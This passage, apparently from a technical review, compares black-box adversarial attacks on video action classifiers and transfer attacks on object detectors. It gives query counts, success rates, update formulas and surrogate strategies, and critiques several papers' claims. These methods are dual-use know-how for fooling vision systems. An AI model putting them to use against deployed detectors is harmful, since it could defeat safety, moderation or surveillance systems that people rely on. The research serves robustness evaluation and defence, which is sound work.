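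V-BAD's targeted attacks succeeded on more than 93% of videos in every test, with averages of roughly 34,000 to 84,000 queries. These averages exclude failed attacks. If each failure counts as 300,000 queries, the averages for CNN+LSTM on UCF-101 become about 99,000 for V-BAD and 215,000 for the pixel-level attack. V-BAD's untargeted attacks succeeded on every video and needed far fewer queries, with averages between 197 and 3,642.

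At ten queries a second, an attack that uses 84,294 queries on one short clip takes more than two hours, which gives the operator ample time to detect it.

#### What the image models contribute

On 20 classes of UCF-101, V-BAD with random patterns took 107,499 queries on average and succeeded on 95% of videos. Patterns from the three image models cut this to 49,797 queries and raised success to 100%. Patterns from ResNet-50 alone took only slightly more queries, 57,361.

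Jiang and colleagues also measured the cosine between the patterns and the target's true gradient. The image models' patterns had a cosine of −0.00027, meaning they pointed very slightly the wrong way. After the queries had set the patch weights, the cosine was 0.0047. Some patches probably matched the gradient while others matched its reverse, so they cancelled out in the overall cosine. Both kinds are equally useful once the attacker knows which patches to flip.

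A cosine of 0.0047 is still tiny, but the formula for random directions predicts cosines of about this size. If the clips had 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual frame size for I3D, the formula predicts 0.0032 for the pixel-level attack, close to the 0.0030 that Jiang and colleagues measured. V-BAD used half as many queries per estimate, so random patterns should give it about 0.0022. The image models roughly doubled that, and random directions would need about four times as many queries to match them.

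#### Queries that a video file can't carry

V-BAD takes its measurements with test changes so small that they pose a practical problem. Their size σ was 0.001 for untargeted attacks and 0.000001 for targeted ones, on the 0 to 1 scale. Because the attack spreads each change over a whole patch, a typical pixel value changes by about a hundredth of one level or less on the 0 to 255 scale, even in the untargeted case.

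Rounding the pixel values for an ordinary video file would make the two clips in a pair practically identical, and compression would add changes much larger than the original difference between them. The attack therefore needs a model that accepts unrounded values. Larger test changes might work against a service that accepts files, but the measured derivatives would be less accurate, and the query counts above might not hold.

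### Two ways to use time

V-BAD treats a video as a set of separate images. Two later attacks use noise that is structured across frames. Both keep a running estimate of the gradient. At each step, they use two queries to test the estimate, first with a little new noise added and then with the same noise subtracted, and shift it towards the version that works better.

#### The motion-excited sampler

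*Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) based the noise on the movement in the clean video. The movement came from either optical flow, which estimates how far each pixel moves between frames, or the motion vectors already stored in compressed video files. The attacker uses each pixel's horizontal and vertical motion as coordinates to look up a value in an array of random noise. Pixels that move the same way therefore get the same noise value, so a moving arm or a still background becomes a block of uniform noise.

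Zhang and colleagues ran V-BAD on the same models for comparison, with ε = 0.03 (7.65 on the 0–255 pixel scale) and a limit of 60,000 queries. They counted each failed attack as 60,000 queries. The table shows their untargeted results. TSN2D applies an image network to frames sampled across the video. The sampler figures are for the version that uses motion vectors, which did better than optical flow in most tests.

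| Dataset and target | V-BAD queries | V-BAD success (%) | Sampler queries | Sampler success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something-V2, I3D | 7,239 | 97.70 | 592 | 100.00 |
| Something-Something-V2, TSN2D | 495 | 100.00 | 244 | 100.00 |
| Kinetics-400, I3D | 4,047 | 99.75 | 2,717 | 99.00 |
| Kinetics-400, TSN2D | 2,623 | 99.75 | 1,715 | 99.75 |
| UCF-101, I3D | 8,819 | 97.03 | 4,748 | 98.02 |
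| UCF-101, TSN2D | 17,638 | 91.09 | 5,353 | 99.00 |

The sampler and V-BAD have the same budget and query limit but require different access to the model. The sampler's loss uses the raw scores of the two highest-scoring classes, whereas V-BAD needs only the top label and its score.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a loss based on probabilities, which did much worse. Against TSN2D on UCF-101, it succeeded 81.19% of the time, with 14,842 queries. They describe this test as covering 30 classes, but 81.19% is 82 out of 101, so it probably covers the full set. If so, V-BAD succeeded more often (91.09%) with less information, though it used somewhat more queries.

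Motion doesn't account for all of the remaining gain either. Zhang and colleagues extended to video an image attack that keeps the same kind of running estimate but ignores motion. Against I3D on Something-Something-V2, this attack took 968 queries, compared with 7,239 for V-BAD and 592 for the sampler. On UCF-101, however, it did much worse than both.

The best evidence that motion helps the attack comes from tests that replaced the motion map with an artificial one. Against I3D on 80 classes of Kinetics-400, the attack took 3,089 queries with the real map, 10,250 with a map that had random values in the moving regions, and 8,610 with one that had values in numerical order. But both artificial maps also break up the blocks of equal noise. Neighbouring entries of a real gradient probably tend to have the same sign, so blocks might help even if they had nothing to do with movement. A test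 using a random map with blocks of similar size would have settled whether motion itself helps.

#### GEO-TRAP

Li, Aich and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, didn't use the motion in the video at all. Their attack, GEO-TRAP, draws one frame of random noise and places a differently warped copy of it in every frame of the clip. An affine warp moves the noise value at position (u, v) to (p, q), where

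p = φ₁₁u + φ₁₂v + φ₁₃ and q = φ₂₁u + φ₂₂v + φ₂₃.

The six φ values can shift, turn, stretch and skew the noise. For the example clip, the attacker samples 3 × 112 × 112 = 37,632 noise values and 16 × 6 = 96 warp values, a total of 37,728 instead of 602,112. The main experiments use a simpler warp that only shifts and resizes the noise. It needs three values per frame, so the total is 37,680. With either warp, nearly all of the reduction comes from using one noise frame for the whole clip.

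Using the same noise in every frame doesn't reliably help by itself. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, it helped in three of four tests, but against I3D on 30 classes of UCF-101 it took 22,908 queries, compared with 15,798 for separate noise in each frame.

Li and colleagues compared GEO-TRAP with the motion-excited sampler on UCF-101 and on Jester, a dataset of 27 hand gestures in which motion matters more than appearance. They used 16-frame clips, ε = 10, and limits of 60,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 200,000 for targeted attacks. The averages include failed attacks. The targeted results on Jester are as follows.

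| Target | Sampler queries | Sampler success (%) | GEO-TRAP queries | GEO-TRAP success (%) | Fewer queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 26,704 | 98.2 | 6,198 | 100.0 | 76.8 |
| SlowFast | 33,087 | 100.0 | 7,788 | 100.0 | 76.5 |
| TPN | 63,721 | 80.9 | 41,294 | 92.6 | 35.2 |
| I3D | 39,037 | 90.7 | 19,542 | 98.2 | 49.9 |

In their introduction, Li and colleagues claim about 73.55% fewer queries for targeted attacks on Jester, with a success rate about 1.8 points higher. The success-rate figure matches the C3D row, but the query figure matches no row, and the average reduction over the four models is about 60%. GEO-TRAP is still clearly better here. When Li and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on I3D five times at ε = 16, GEO-TRAP's averages ranged from 5,758 to 11,782 queries, and the sampler's from 20,290 to 25,312.

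Targeted attacks on UCF-101 were much harder. GEO-TRAP succeeded on 95.0% of videos against SlowFast and 85.8% against C3D, but on only 40.0% against TPN, even with an average of 141,629 queries. Raising ε to 16 increased the success rate to 98.0% against C3D but only to 45.5% against TPN. Something other than the perturbation budget seems to make TPN hard to attack this way.

Li and colleagues suggest that structured noise disrupts the motion in a video, but their comparison of warps points to another possible explanation. In the targeted attack on I3D with Jester, noise that only shifted from frame to frame took 46,683 queries, more than the sampler took. Noise that only changed size took 14,019, fewer than the combined warp in the main results. Against both C3D and SlowFast, shifting alone took fewer queries than the sampler. Changing size alone took about half as many as shifting alone,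 though slightly more than the combined warp.

Enlarged noise consists of blocks similar to the sampler's, so both attacks may work partly because they make neighbouring pixels change together. The block size varies from frame to frame, so variation over time may also contribute. Resizing the noise by the same amount in every frame would help test this.

The GEO-TRAP figures are not comparable with V-BAD's original ones, because GEO-TRAP used a smaller ε and a lower query limit. GEO-TRAP also needs more access, because it uses the probabilities of the top two classes in an untargeted attack and the probability of the chosen class in a targeted one, even when that class is far from the top.

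### Searching with labels alone

If the target returns only a label, small changes to the clip usually produce the same answer, and the difference between two queries is zero. The solution is to measure something else. Let θ be a direction from the clean clip, and let d(θ) be the shortest distance along it at which the label changes:

d(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y.

The attacker can find the distance to the decision boundary along a direction θ by binary search, using only the model's labels. If the label is right at distance 0 and wrong at distance 1,024, the attacker tests 512, then 256 or 768, and so on, and after ten queries has located the boundary to within 1. In most places this distance changes smoothly with θ, so the attacker can estimate its gradient from random changes to θ and look for a direction in which the boundary is closer. The image attack OPT works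 this way.

Sign-OPT, a later version, saves most of those queries. It checks only whether a slightly changed direction is better or worse than the current one, which takes one query. The attacker changes the clip along the new direction by the old distance. If the target mislabels the result, the boundary is nearer in the new direction.

These attacks begin with a clip that the target model already mislabels, usually because the starting direction points to a video of another class. Since they succeed from the first step, a 100% success rate is less informative than how small the perturbation becomes for a given number of queries. The studies below measure this by the mean absolute perturbation, which is the average size of the change over all the pixels in the clip.

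#### Choosing frames and regions

*Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extends OPT to video and tries to shrink the search by perturbing only some frames and regions. To rank the frames, the attacker restores one frame at a time to its clean state. If the target still gives the wrong label with a high score, that frame is unimportant and can stay clean. This ranking uses the top score as well as the label, so the attack is not strictly label-only. To choose regions, the attacker uses a standard saliency method, which needs no queries and picks out areas that stand out from their surroundings.

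In untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, the median number of queries was 17,998 for plain OPT, 16,292 with frame selection, and 12,940 with both frame and region selection. Region selection accounted for most of this reduction. The mean perturbation fell from 4.25 to 3.03. In targeted attacks on the same model, frame selection alone raised the median from 207,945 to 313,229 queries, because choosing frames used almost 40% of them. With both frame and region selection, the median was 167,217, but the mean perturbation rose from 9.1 to 10.9.

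*Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Wang, Sha and Yang, 2021) replaced the frame-by-frame ranking with a learned one. A policy network takes as input the difference between the clean video and one from another class, and removes frames from the perturbation one by one. The reward is 1 if the clip is still mislabelled, 0 if the removal restores the right label, and −1 if the network picks the same frame twice. The attack then applies Sign-OPT to the remaining frames.

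All four methods ran until the mean perturbation fell to 3 for untargeted attacks or 9 for targeted ones, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The table gives the average number of queries on UCF-101. LRCN is another model that combines an image network with a recurrent one.

| Attack | C3D, untargeted | LRCN, untargeted | C3D, targeted | LRCN, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 54,314 | 12,012 | 124,768 | 214,719 |
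| OPT with heuristic selection | 49,649 | 12,585 | 198,686 | 265,144 |
| Sign-OPT, all frames | 13,306 | 4,945 | 31,640 | 32,485 |
| Sign-OPT with learned selection | 4,173 | 2,202 | 12,991 | 18,472 |

Querying only for a sign made more difference than the choice of frames. Against C3D, it cut OPT's queries by about three quarters, and learned frame selection then cut the remainder by about two thirds. The heuristic version did worse than plain OPT in three of the four columns here and in all four HMDB-51 tests. This contradicts the savings of 27% to 32% that Wei and colleagues found for untargeted attacks. They reported medians and didn't require the attacks to reach the same perturbation size, which may explain part of the difference.

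The table leaves out the queries used to train the policy network, about 17,600 for untargeted attacks and 30,050 for targeted ones. Compared with Sign-OPT, an untargeted attacker saves enough queries to make up for this training after two videos against C3D on UCF-101, but only after about eleven on HMDB-51. The training also used videos from the target model's training set, which an outside attacker may not have. Someone who wants to alter a single clip would often need fewer queries with Sign-OPT alone.

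### Combining a surrogate with a few queries

V-BAD already combines a surrogate with queries, but it needs thousands of queries because it uses them to estimate a gradient. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition*, used queries only to check finished perturbations, with the target returning only a label.

Their surrogate is a video model trained on a different dataset from the target's, with only some classes in common. Because the surrogate may have no class for the correct label, the attack disrupts its features instead, as Image-to-Video does:

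1. Compute the feature vector z of the clean video on the surrogate.
2. Draw a random vector and remove the part of it that lies along z, which leaves a direction perpendicular to z.
3. Perturb the video so that its features move along that direction.
4. Send the result to the target. If the label hasn't changed, draw a new direction perpendicular to z and to all the earlier ones, and try again.

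For example, if z = (1, 0, 0) and the first random vector is (2, 3, 0), the first direction is (0, 1, 0). If the next random vector is (1, 2, 4), removing the parts along z and the first direction and then rescaling gives (0, 0, 1). Each attempt therefore disrupts the features in a new way instead of repeating a failed one.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on four datasets and six architectures, two of them transformers. They report success rates 8% higher than those of the best query attacks and 12% higher than those of the best transfer attacks. On Kinetics-400, the gain over transfer attacks was 7% with only ten queries.

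As with the best-of-pool rate for deepfake detectors, much of the benefit may come from having several tries. A transfer attacker with ten surrogates could also send ten versions and keep the one that works, so the fairest test of the perpendicular directions would give both methods the same number of tries. In practice, though, the method differs greatly from V-BAD because each query is a complete attack. It doesn't depend on measuring tiny differences between scores, and an operator would have much less activity to notice.

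### Do the rankings hold up?

*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) lists results for many of these attacks on the same models and datasets. In the rows for TSM, TSN and C3D, V-BAD used fewer queries than the motion-excited sampler and succeeded more often in all six combinations of model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order. On C3D with HMDB-51, for instance, V-BAD took 4,107 queries and succeeded on 78% of videos, while the sampler took 6,491 and succeeded on 68%.

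V-BAD also used fewer queries than GEO-TRAP in all six, though neither was consistently more successful. The conditions weren't equal, because GEO-TRAP's perturbations were smaller, with a mean of 5.2 to 5.9, compared with 5.9 to 6.8 for V-BAD. GEO-TRAP used fewer queries than the sampler in every case, as Li and colleagues had found, so this ranking is the best supported of the three.

Ramesh Babu and colleagues' own attack uses two agents that learn from the target's confidence scores. One chooses frames, and the other chooses a large patch and then a smaller one inside it. The attack adds a distortion there, repeats until the target gives a wrong label, and then removes any unnecessary distortion.

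The new attack took fewer queries than AstFocus, an earlier attack in which agents also choose frames and patches, but it succeeded on a smaller share of videos. Against TSM on UCF-101, the version with the fewest queries took 306 and succeeded on 94% of videos, while AstFocus took 1,138 and succeeded on 96%. On HMDB-51, the new attack took 600 queries for 90% success, and AstFocus took 1,529 for 100%. The agents trained on 70% of each dataset's videos, and the table has no separate count for the queries used in training.

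The mean perturbation is small, between 0.7 and 2.5 in the TSM and TSN tests, compared with more than 3 for AstFocus. But the mean over the whole clip is a poor measure of visibility when the attack changes only a few patches. A change of 40 levels in 2% of the pixels gives a mean of 0.8, and a viewer could easily notice it.

One set of perturbation figures is also doubtful. The three versions of the new attack have mean perturbations of 0.835, 1.824 and 1.016 for TSM on HMDB-51, and the same values appear for C3D, so someone probably copied them from one row to the other.

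## Transfer experiments on object detectors

An attacker has to change only one answer per clip to fool a video classifier, but a detector returns a list of boxes. A perturbation that removes every box from one detector's output can leave another detector almost unaffected. Chen, He and colleagues (2020) noted in *Relevance Attack on Detectors* that most earlier attacks with small perturbations lowered the mAP of unseen detectors by only 5% to 10%, even when the surrogate and target differed only in their backbones. Later attacks did much more damage, partly because they used better methods and partly because they changed the image more.

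### Three kinds of error

A detector can miss an object, give it the wrong label or report an object that isn't there. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, tested a family of attacks called TOG, which lets the attacker choose the error. To make objects vanish, the attacker computes the objectness loss J_obj as if the correct answer were an empty list, written ∅, and repeats the step

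x_(t+1) = clip( x_t − α · sign(∇J_obj(x_t, ∅)) ).

Each step moves the detector's output closer to an empty list. Changing the minus sign to a plus moves the output away from an empty list, and the detector reports objects that don't exist. To make the detector mislabel objects, the attacker keeps the correct boxes, replaces their labels with the chosen ones and lowers the whole loss.

These attacks work very well on the detector that supplies the gradients. An untargeted version, with ten steps and a maximum change of about 8, reduced five detectors' mAP from 67–83% to below 3%.

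Each type of error needs its own measure of success. For vanishing, Chow and colleagues count the share of originally detected objects that no longer have a box in the same place. For mislabelling, the box must stay in place and have the label the attacker chose. For invented objects, they count the images that have more boxes than before, so one extra box counts as much as fifty. An attack that removes three real boxes and adds two false ones counts as a failure here, even though every remaining box may be wrong.

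A perturbation may also cause a different error on the target than on the surrogate. Chow and colleagues show this with an image of a person and a bicycle, perturbed using SSD300, a one-stage detector, as the surrogate. The vanishing attack also made SSD512, a version with larger inputs, miss both objects, but it caused a different error on a YOLOv3 model. This is their only example, so it's unclear how often the intended error transfers.

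### Backbones, algorithms and input sizes

Detectors can differ in their backbone, their detection algorithm and the size to which they resize images. Chow and colleagues tested transfer between five detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes. Two were YOLOv3 models with different backbones, Darknet and MobileNet. The other three, SSD300, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN, used a VGG-16 backbone. The table, calculated from their results, shows the percentage of the target's mAP that the untargeted TOG attack removed.

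| Surrogate | YOLOv3, Darknet | YOLOv3, MobileNet | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet | surrogate | 16 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 11 | surrogate | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| SSD300 | 32 | 40 | surrogate | 51 | 25 |
| SSD512 | 33 | 36 | 24 | surrogate | 47 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 | surrogate |

Chow and colleagues conclude that a shared backbone doesn't necessarily produce good transfer, because attacks made on Faster R-CNN hardly affected either SSD model. But attacks made on SSD512 removed almost half of Faster R-CNN's mAP. A shared algorithm didn't guarantee good transfer either, since attacks made on each of the two YOLOv3 models transferred poorly to the other. Both were more vulnerable to attacks made on SSD than to each other's.

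The choice of surrogate therefore made more difference here than any single property it shared with the target. Mamede and colleagues found a clear benefit from a shared backbone in their deepfake experiments, but they compared many pairs that matched in other respects. Such a comparison isn't possible with only five detectors.

Resizing matters because a perturbation depends on exact pixel values. For example, the changes in a block of 2 by 2 pixels might be +8, −8, +8 and −8. If the target halves the image's height and width by averaging each block, the changes cancel out. If it keeps one pixel from each block instead, a change of +8 or −8 remains.

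Chow and colleagues perturbed images for Faster R-CNN, usually at 600 by 600 pixels, and then ran the same detector at other sizes. The table gives the detector's mAP for three attacks. DAG tries to make the detector predict a random wrong label for each proposed region. RAP lowers the objectness of the proposals and distorts their boxes. Both need region proposals, so an attacker can't compute them on YOLO or SSD.

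| Attack | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.33 | 67.85 | 68.00 | 67.37 | 67.91 | 67.76 |
| TOG | 50.15 | 29.50 | 15.07 | 2.64 | 6.84 | 3.86 |
| DAG | 62.89 | 59.82 | 46.58 | 2.84 | 30.96 | 13.75 |
| RAP | 58.45 | 54.32 | 56.96 | 4.78 | 53.21 | 50.12 |

RAP lost most of its effect at every other size, while TOG still worked well unless the image shrank considerably. Enlarging an image weakened the attacks less than shrinking it, presumably because shrinking discards part of the perturbation. These results may be too favourable to the attacker, because Chow and colleagues used nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels, after finding that it preserved the perturbation better. In practice, the target's operator decides how to resize the image.

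Resizing also can't fully explain why attacks generated on Faster R-CNN failed against SSD512. After the perturbed images were shrunk from 600 to 500 pixels, they still reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by more than three quarters, so much of the perturbation should have survived at 512 pixels.

Perturbation size also affects how well an attack transfers. UEA, which trains a network to generate perturbations, transferred from Faster R-CNN much better than TOG did and left the other four detectors with an mAP between 32% and 52%. But its largest change to a pixel value was about 87 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 8 for TOG. Chow and colleagues attribute UEA's better transfer to this greater distortion.

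Chow and colleagues tested transfer only between detectors trained on the same dataset. The surrogate and target also shared a training dataset in the other detector-to-detector experiments below. An attacker without access to the target's training data might do worse.

### The relevance attack

Chen and colleagues looked for something that detectors of different designs share, and chose the relevance map, which shows how much each pixel contributed to a given output. It is similar to the heat maps that Wei and colleagues used to rank video frames, but is calculated differently.

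To make the map, an analyst starts with the relevance of the chosen output and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. For layers with no negative activations, the rule is

Rₙ = Σ_m ( aₙw⁺ₙₘ / Σ_k a_k w⁺_km ) · R_m,

where R_m is the relevance of unit m in the later layer, aₙ is the activation of unit n in the earlier layer, and w⁺ₙₘ is the weight between them, with negative weights set to zero. Suppose a unit with relevance 0.5 has three inputs with activations 3, 1 and 2 and weights 1, 2 and −1. Their positive contributions are 3, 2 and 0, so they receive relevance of 0.3, 0.2 and 0. Repeating this down to the pixels gives the map. A second rule covers layers that can have negative values.

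The attack selects the 20 detections with the highest confidence and makes one relevance map for all their class outputs. It then computes the map's gradient with respect to each pixel and alters the image to reduce the relevance. It also averages gradients over copies of the image with the pixel values halved, quartered and so on. The main test used ten steps with ε = 16.

Chen and colleagues argue that suppressing the surrogate's map should disrupt other detectors because their maps look alike. They support this with example images but don't measure the similarity.

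The experiments used YOLOv3 as the surrogate to perturb all 5,000 validation images of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. The table gives the mAP of eight other detectors. In the control, the images were resized as for the attack and had random noise added. The DAG results come from a version modified to work on YOLOv3.

| Target | No attack | Control | DAG | Relevance attack |
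|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 16.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 19.1 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 22.3 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 35.0 |

Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that mAP more than halved on all eight detectors, but their results show this for only six. Hybrid Task Cascade's mAP fell by 49% and EfficientDet's by 35%.

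The measured effect is even smaller relative to the control, with the attack removing between 28% and 48% of mAP. Some of the damage may therefore come from resizing or from any disturbance of similar size. This comparison puts the attack at a disadvantage because the control's noise was stronger, with a standard deviation of 9, while the attack's root-mean-square change was about 6.5. The attack's own effect probably lies between the two sets of figures.

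Averaging over dimmed copies of the image strengthened the relevance attack, lowering the average mAP across the eight detectors after the attack from 25.0% to 21.1%. After DAG, the average was 27.5%. Chen and colleagues state that they gave DAG the same update rule as their own attack, and that rule includes the copies. If so, the copies don't explain the relevance attack's lead of 6.4 points over DAG.

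#### Other surrogates

Perturbations made on an image classifier can also transfer to detectors. A network that learned to generate perturbations from paintings, with the classifier Inception-v3 as its surrogate, lowered the average mAP to 26.5%, slightly below DAG's result. A plain iterative attack on Inception-v3 lowered mAP less than the noise control did on all eight detectors in the table. As in the Image-to-Video experiments, a surrogate from another task can be useful only with a suitable attack.

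The relevance attack was weaker with surrogates other than YOLOv3. It reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 17.0% with YOLOv3, but only to 25.7% with RetinaNet and 26.5% with Mask R-CNN. The Mask R-CNN result is surprising because Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN, and the two models here had the same type of backbone. YOLOv3 was a poor surrogate in the tests by Chow and colleagues, so the results don't show that any one detector is generally the best surrogate.

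Chen and colleagues also tested models that draw an outline around each object as well as a box. With Mask R-CNN as the surrogate, the attack removed about 71% of the outline mAP of Cascade Mask R-CNN and Hybrid Task Cascade, but only about a quarter of their box mAP. Such a large gap is odd because these models draw each outline inside a detected box, and Chen and colleagues don't explain it.

### Changing several labels together

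The attacks above succeed if they damage the detector's output in any way. Giving one object a particular wrong label is harder, partly because detectors use the rest of the scene as evidence. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, therefore changed other detections too, so that the wrong label would fit its surroundings. For example, to make a detector label a bird as a table, their attack might also make it label a second bird as a chair and detect another chair nearby. They call the main target the victim and the other objects helpers.

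The attacker first counts how often each pair of labels appears together in a set of ordinary images, and records their usual distances and sizes. The attack then works as follows:

1. Choose a new label for the victim object and perturb the image so that the surrogates predict it.
2. Send the image to the target. Stop if the victim has the chosen label.
3. Otherwise, choose a helper label at random, favouring labels that often appear with the victim's new label. Give it to an existing object, or add an object with a typical position and size.
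4. Make a new perturbation for the whole list of labels, and try again.

The attack needs two to six queries to the target model. It uses the outputs only to decide when to stop, but this still makes it a combined attack rather than a pure transfer attack.

Cai and colleagues used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together as surrogates and tested 500 images from each of VOC and COCO, each containing two to six objects. An attack counted as successful if the target model detected the chosen label in a box whose IoU with the victim object was above 0.3. The table gives the success rates in per cent on VOC at ε = 20. The baseline, TOG, changes only the victim object.

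| Target | Victim alone | Random helpers | Plausible helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 24.0 | 31.0 | 35.2 |
| Libra R-CNN | 21.4 | 29.6 | 38.4 |
| FoveaBox | 34.4 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| FreeAnchor | 41.8 | 54.4 | 56.6 |
| DETR | 14.4 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 37.6 | 52.6 | 58.4 |

Cai and colleagues report an improvement of up to 20 percentage points (20.8 in their table, on Deformable DETR). However, helpers with random labels and positions already provided much of the improvement. Average success was 28.9% without helpers, 40.3% with random helpers and 45.7% with plausible ones. On COCO at the same budget, the averages were 18.6%, 27.9% and 30.4%, respectively.

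Random helpers may work partly because they give the attacker several attempts, whereas the baseline has only one. Comparing plausible helpers with random ones is therefore fairer than comparing them with the baseline. In that comparison, a plausible scene adds about 5 points to the success rate on VOC and 2.5 on COCO, and each success rate has a margin of error of up to about ±4 points.

#### A version without queries

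Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, removed the queries and made the target harder to fool by adding a check that rejects a list of labels if any two of them never appear together in the training images. The attacker has one attempt, so it must choose all the labels in advance.

They illustrate the problem with a scene that contains a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. The attacker wants the detector to report the crosswalk as a boat. If only that label changes, the detector reports a person, a boat and a stop sign. Boats and stop signs never appear together in the training images, so the check detects the attack. To avoid this, the attacker must also change the stop sign's label.

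To choose its new label, the attacker uses a table made in advance on the surrogate. Each entry gives the share of attempts in which the attack turned an object with one label into an object with another. Suppose only person, water and bird appear with boats, and the table gives these success rates for a stop sign:

- to water: 60%
- to bird: 45%
- to person: 30%

The attacker chooses water and leaves the person unchanged. The new list is person, boat and water, and it passes if all three pairs appear in the training images. If the crosswalk becomes a boat 70% of the time and the two changes are independent, both work on the surrogate in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases. The overall success rate could be higher, because the list also passes if the stop sign disappears.

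The published procedure checks that each helper label appears with the victim's new label, but not that the helper labels appear with one another. In scenes with more objects, it could therefore choose two helper labels that both appear with boats but never with each other, and the target would reject the result.

Cai and colleagues tested 500 VOC images on RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox, using Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and ε = 20. An attack succeeded only if the victim object got the target label and the list passed the check. Average success was 27.6% with random helper labels, 47.0% with labels chosen at random from those that appear with the target label, and 49.6% with labels chosen using the table. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing labels that fit the check. These rates aren't comparable with those of the earlier attack, because an attack with random labels can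 now fail even when the victim object gets the target label.

Cai and colleagues also compared the new attack, which makes a single attempt, with a version that gets feedback. With feedback, three attempts succeeded on 47.9% of images, slightly less than the single attempt, and six attempts succeeded on 61.7%. At ε = 10, the single attempt succeeded on only 26.3% of images, about as often as two attempts with feedback. Success also depended on the surrogate, and at ε = 20 the success rate against RetinaNet was 44.0% with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and 27.2% with Libra R-CNN.

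The attack assumes that the attacker and the target use the same labels and the same record of which labels appear together. Making the table also takes a lot of computation. COCO's 80 classes give 80 × 79 = 6,320 possible label changes to test, and the attacker needs a separate table for each surrogate and budget.

### An attack for many detector types

Attacks such as DAG and RAP depend on parts that many detectors don't have. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LGP, an attack that needs only a detector's raw boxes and class scores, before any NMS. For each object, LGP selects five boxes that overlap the object well and five with high scores, then follows the best-matching boxes from step to step. It changes the size of these boxes, moves them away from the object and makes the detector classify them as background.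 A further term concentrates the perturbation on the objects.

LGP lowered the mAP of eight types of COCO detector from 48–61% to 1–12%, using the same settings for every model except for one setting that depended on the dataset. These were white-box tests, and an attack that can be computed on many detectors doesn't necessarily transfer well between them. In a separate test, Li and colleagues made perturbations on Faster R-CNN and applied them to four other detectors. The table gives the targets' mAP.

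| Target | No attack | TOG | DAG | LGP | LGP, three backbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 54.0 | 20.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| FCOS | 54.0 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| GFL | 59.0 | 42.7 | 32.7 | 34.2 | 15.6 |
| DetectoRS | 61.0 | 41.4 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 17.5 |

LGP transferred no better than the older DAG, which lowered average mAP slightly more (to 20.7%, against 21.4% for LGP). The improvement came from combining perturbations made on three versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones, which lowered the average to 11.4%. Combining perturbations can also make the total change to the image larger. Li and colleagues say they kept image quality about the same for all the transfer attacks, but they don't report image quality separately for the combined version.

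Chow and colleagues found that DAG perturbations made on Faster R-CNN removed at most 3% of another detector's mAP, whereas in the test by Li and colleagues, DAG removed between 45% and 80%. The two tests used different detectors, but the strength of the perturbation probably matters too. In the earlier test, DAG left about half of the pixels unchanged. Chen and colleagues replaced DAG's update rule because the original made perturbations too small to transfer well. The early evidence that attacks on detectors hardly transfer may therefore partly reflect how small some of the perturbations were.

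### Detection transformers

Perturbations made on convolutional detectors can also fool detection transformers. In the first study by Cai and colleagues, the targeted attack succeeded more often against Deformable DETR than against any other unseen detector, while the original DETR was among the hardest to fool. Li and colleagues found that LGP perturbations made on Faster R-CNN lowered Deformable DETR's mAP from 60.7% to 25.8%. Detection transformers remove NMS and pair each object with one output, but this evidently doesn't prevent transfer.

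Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, tested transfer in the other direction. They attacked four versions of DETR, with ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbones, and applied the results to the other versions and to Faster R-CNN. They used COCO and KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. Their transfer rate is

transfer rate = (mAP lost by the target) / (mAP lost by the surrogate).

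An iterative attack lowered the mAP of DETR with ResNet-50 on COCO from 42.0% to 9.5%, a loss of 32.5 points. The attack's transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was 54.8%, so Faster R-CNN lost about 17.8 points.

Attacks transferred well between versions of DETR. On COCO, the iterative attack had transfer rates of 94% to 109%, so it sometimes did more damage to the target than to the surrogate. Transfer to Faster R-CNN was lower. Across three attacks, the rates were 51% to 71% on COCO and 72% to 106% on KITTI. Nazeri and colleagues call this transfer limited and conclude that FGSM, the single-step attack, transfers best to Faster R-CNN.

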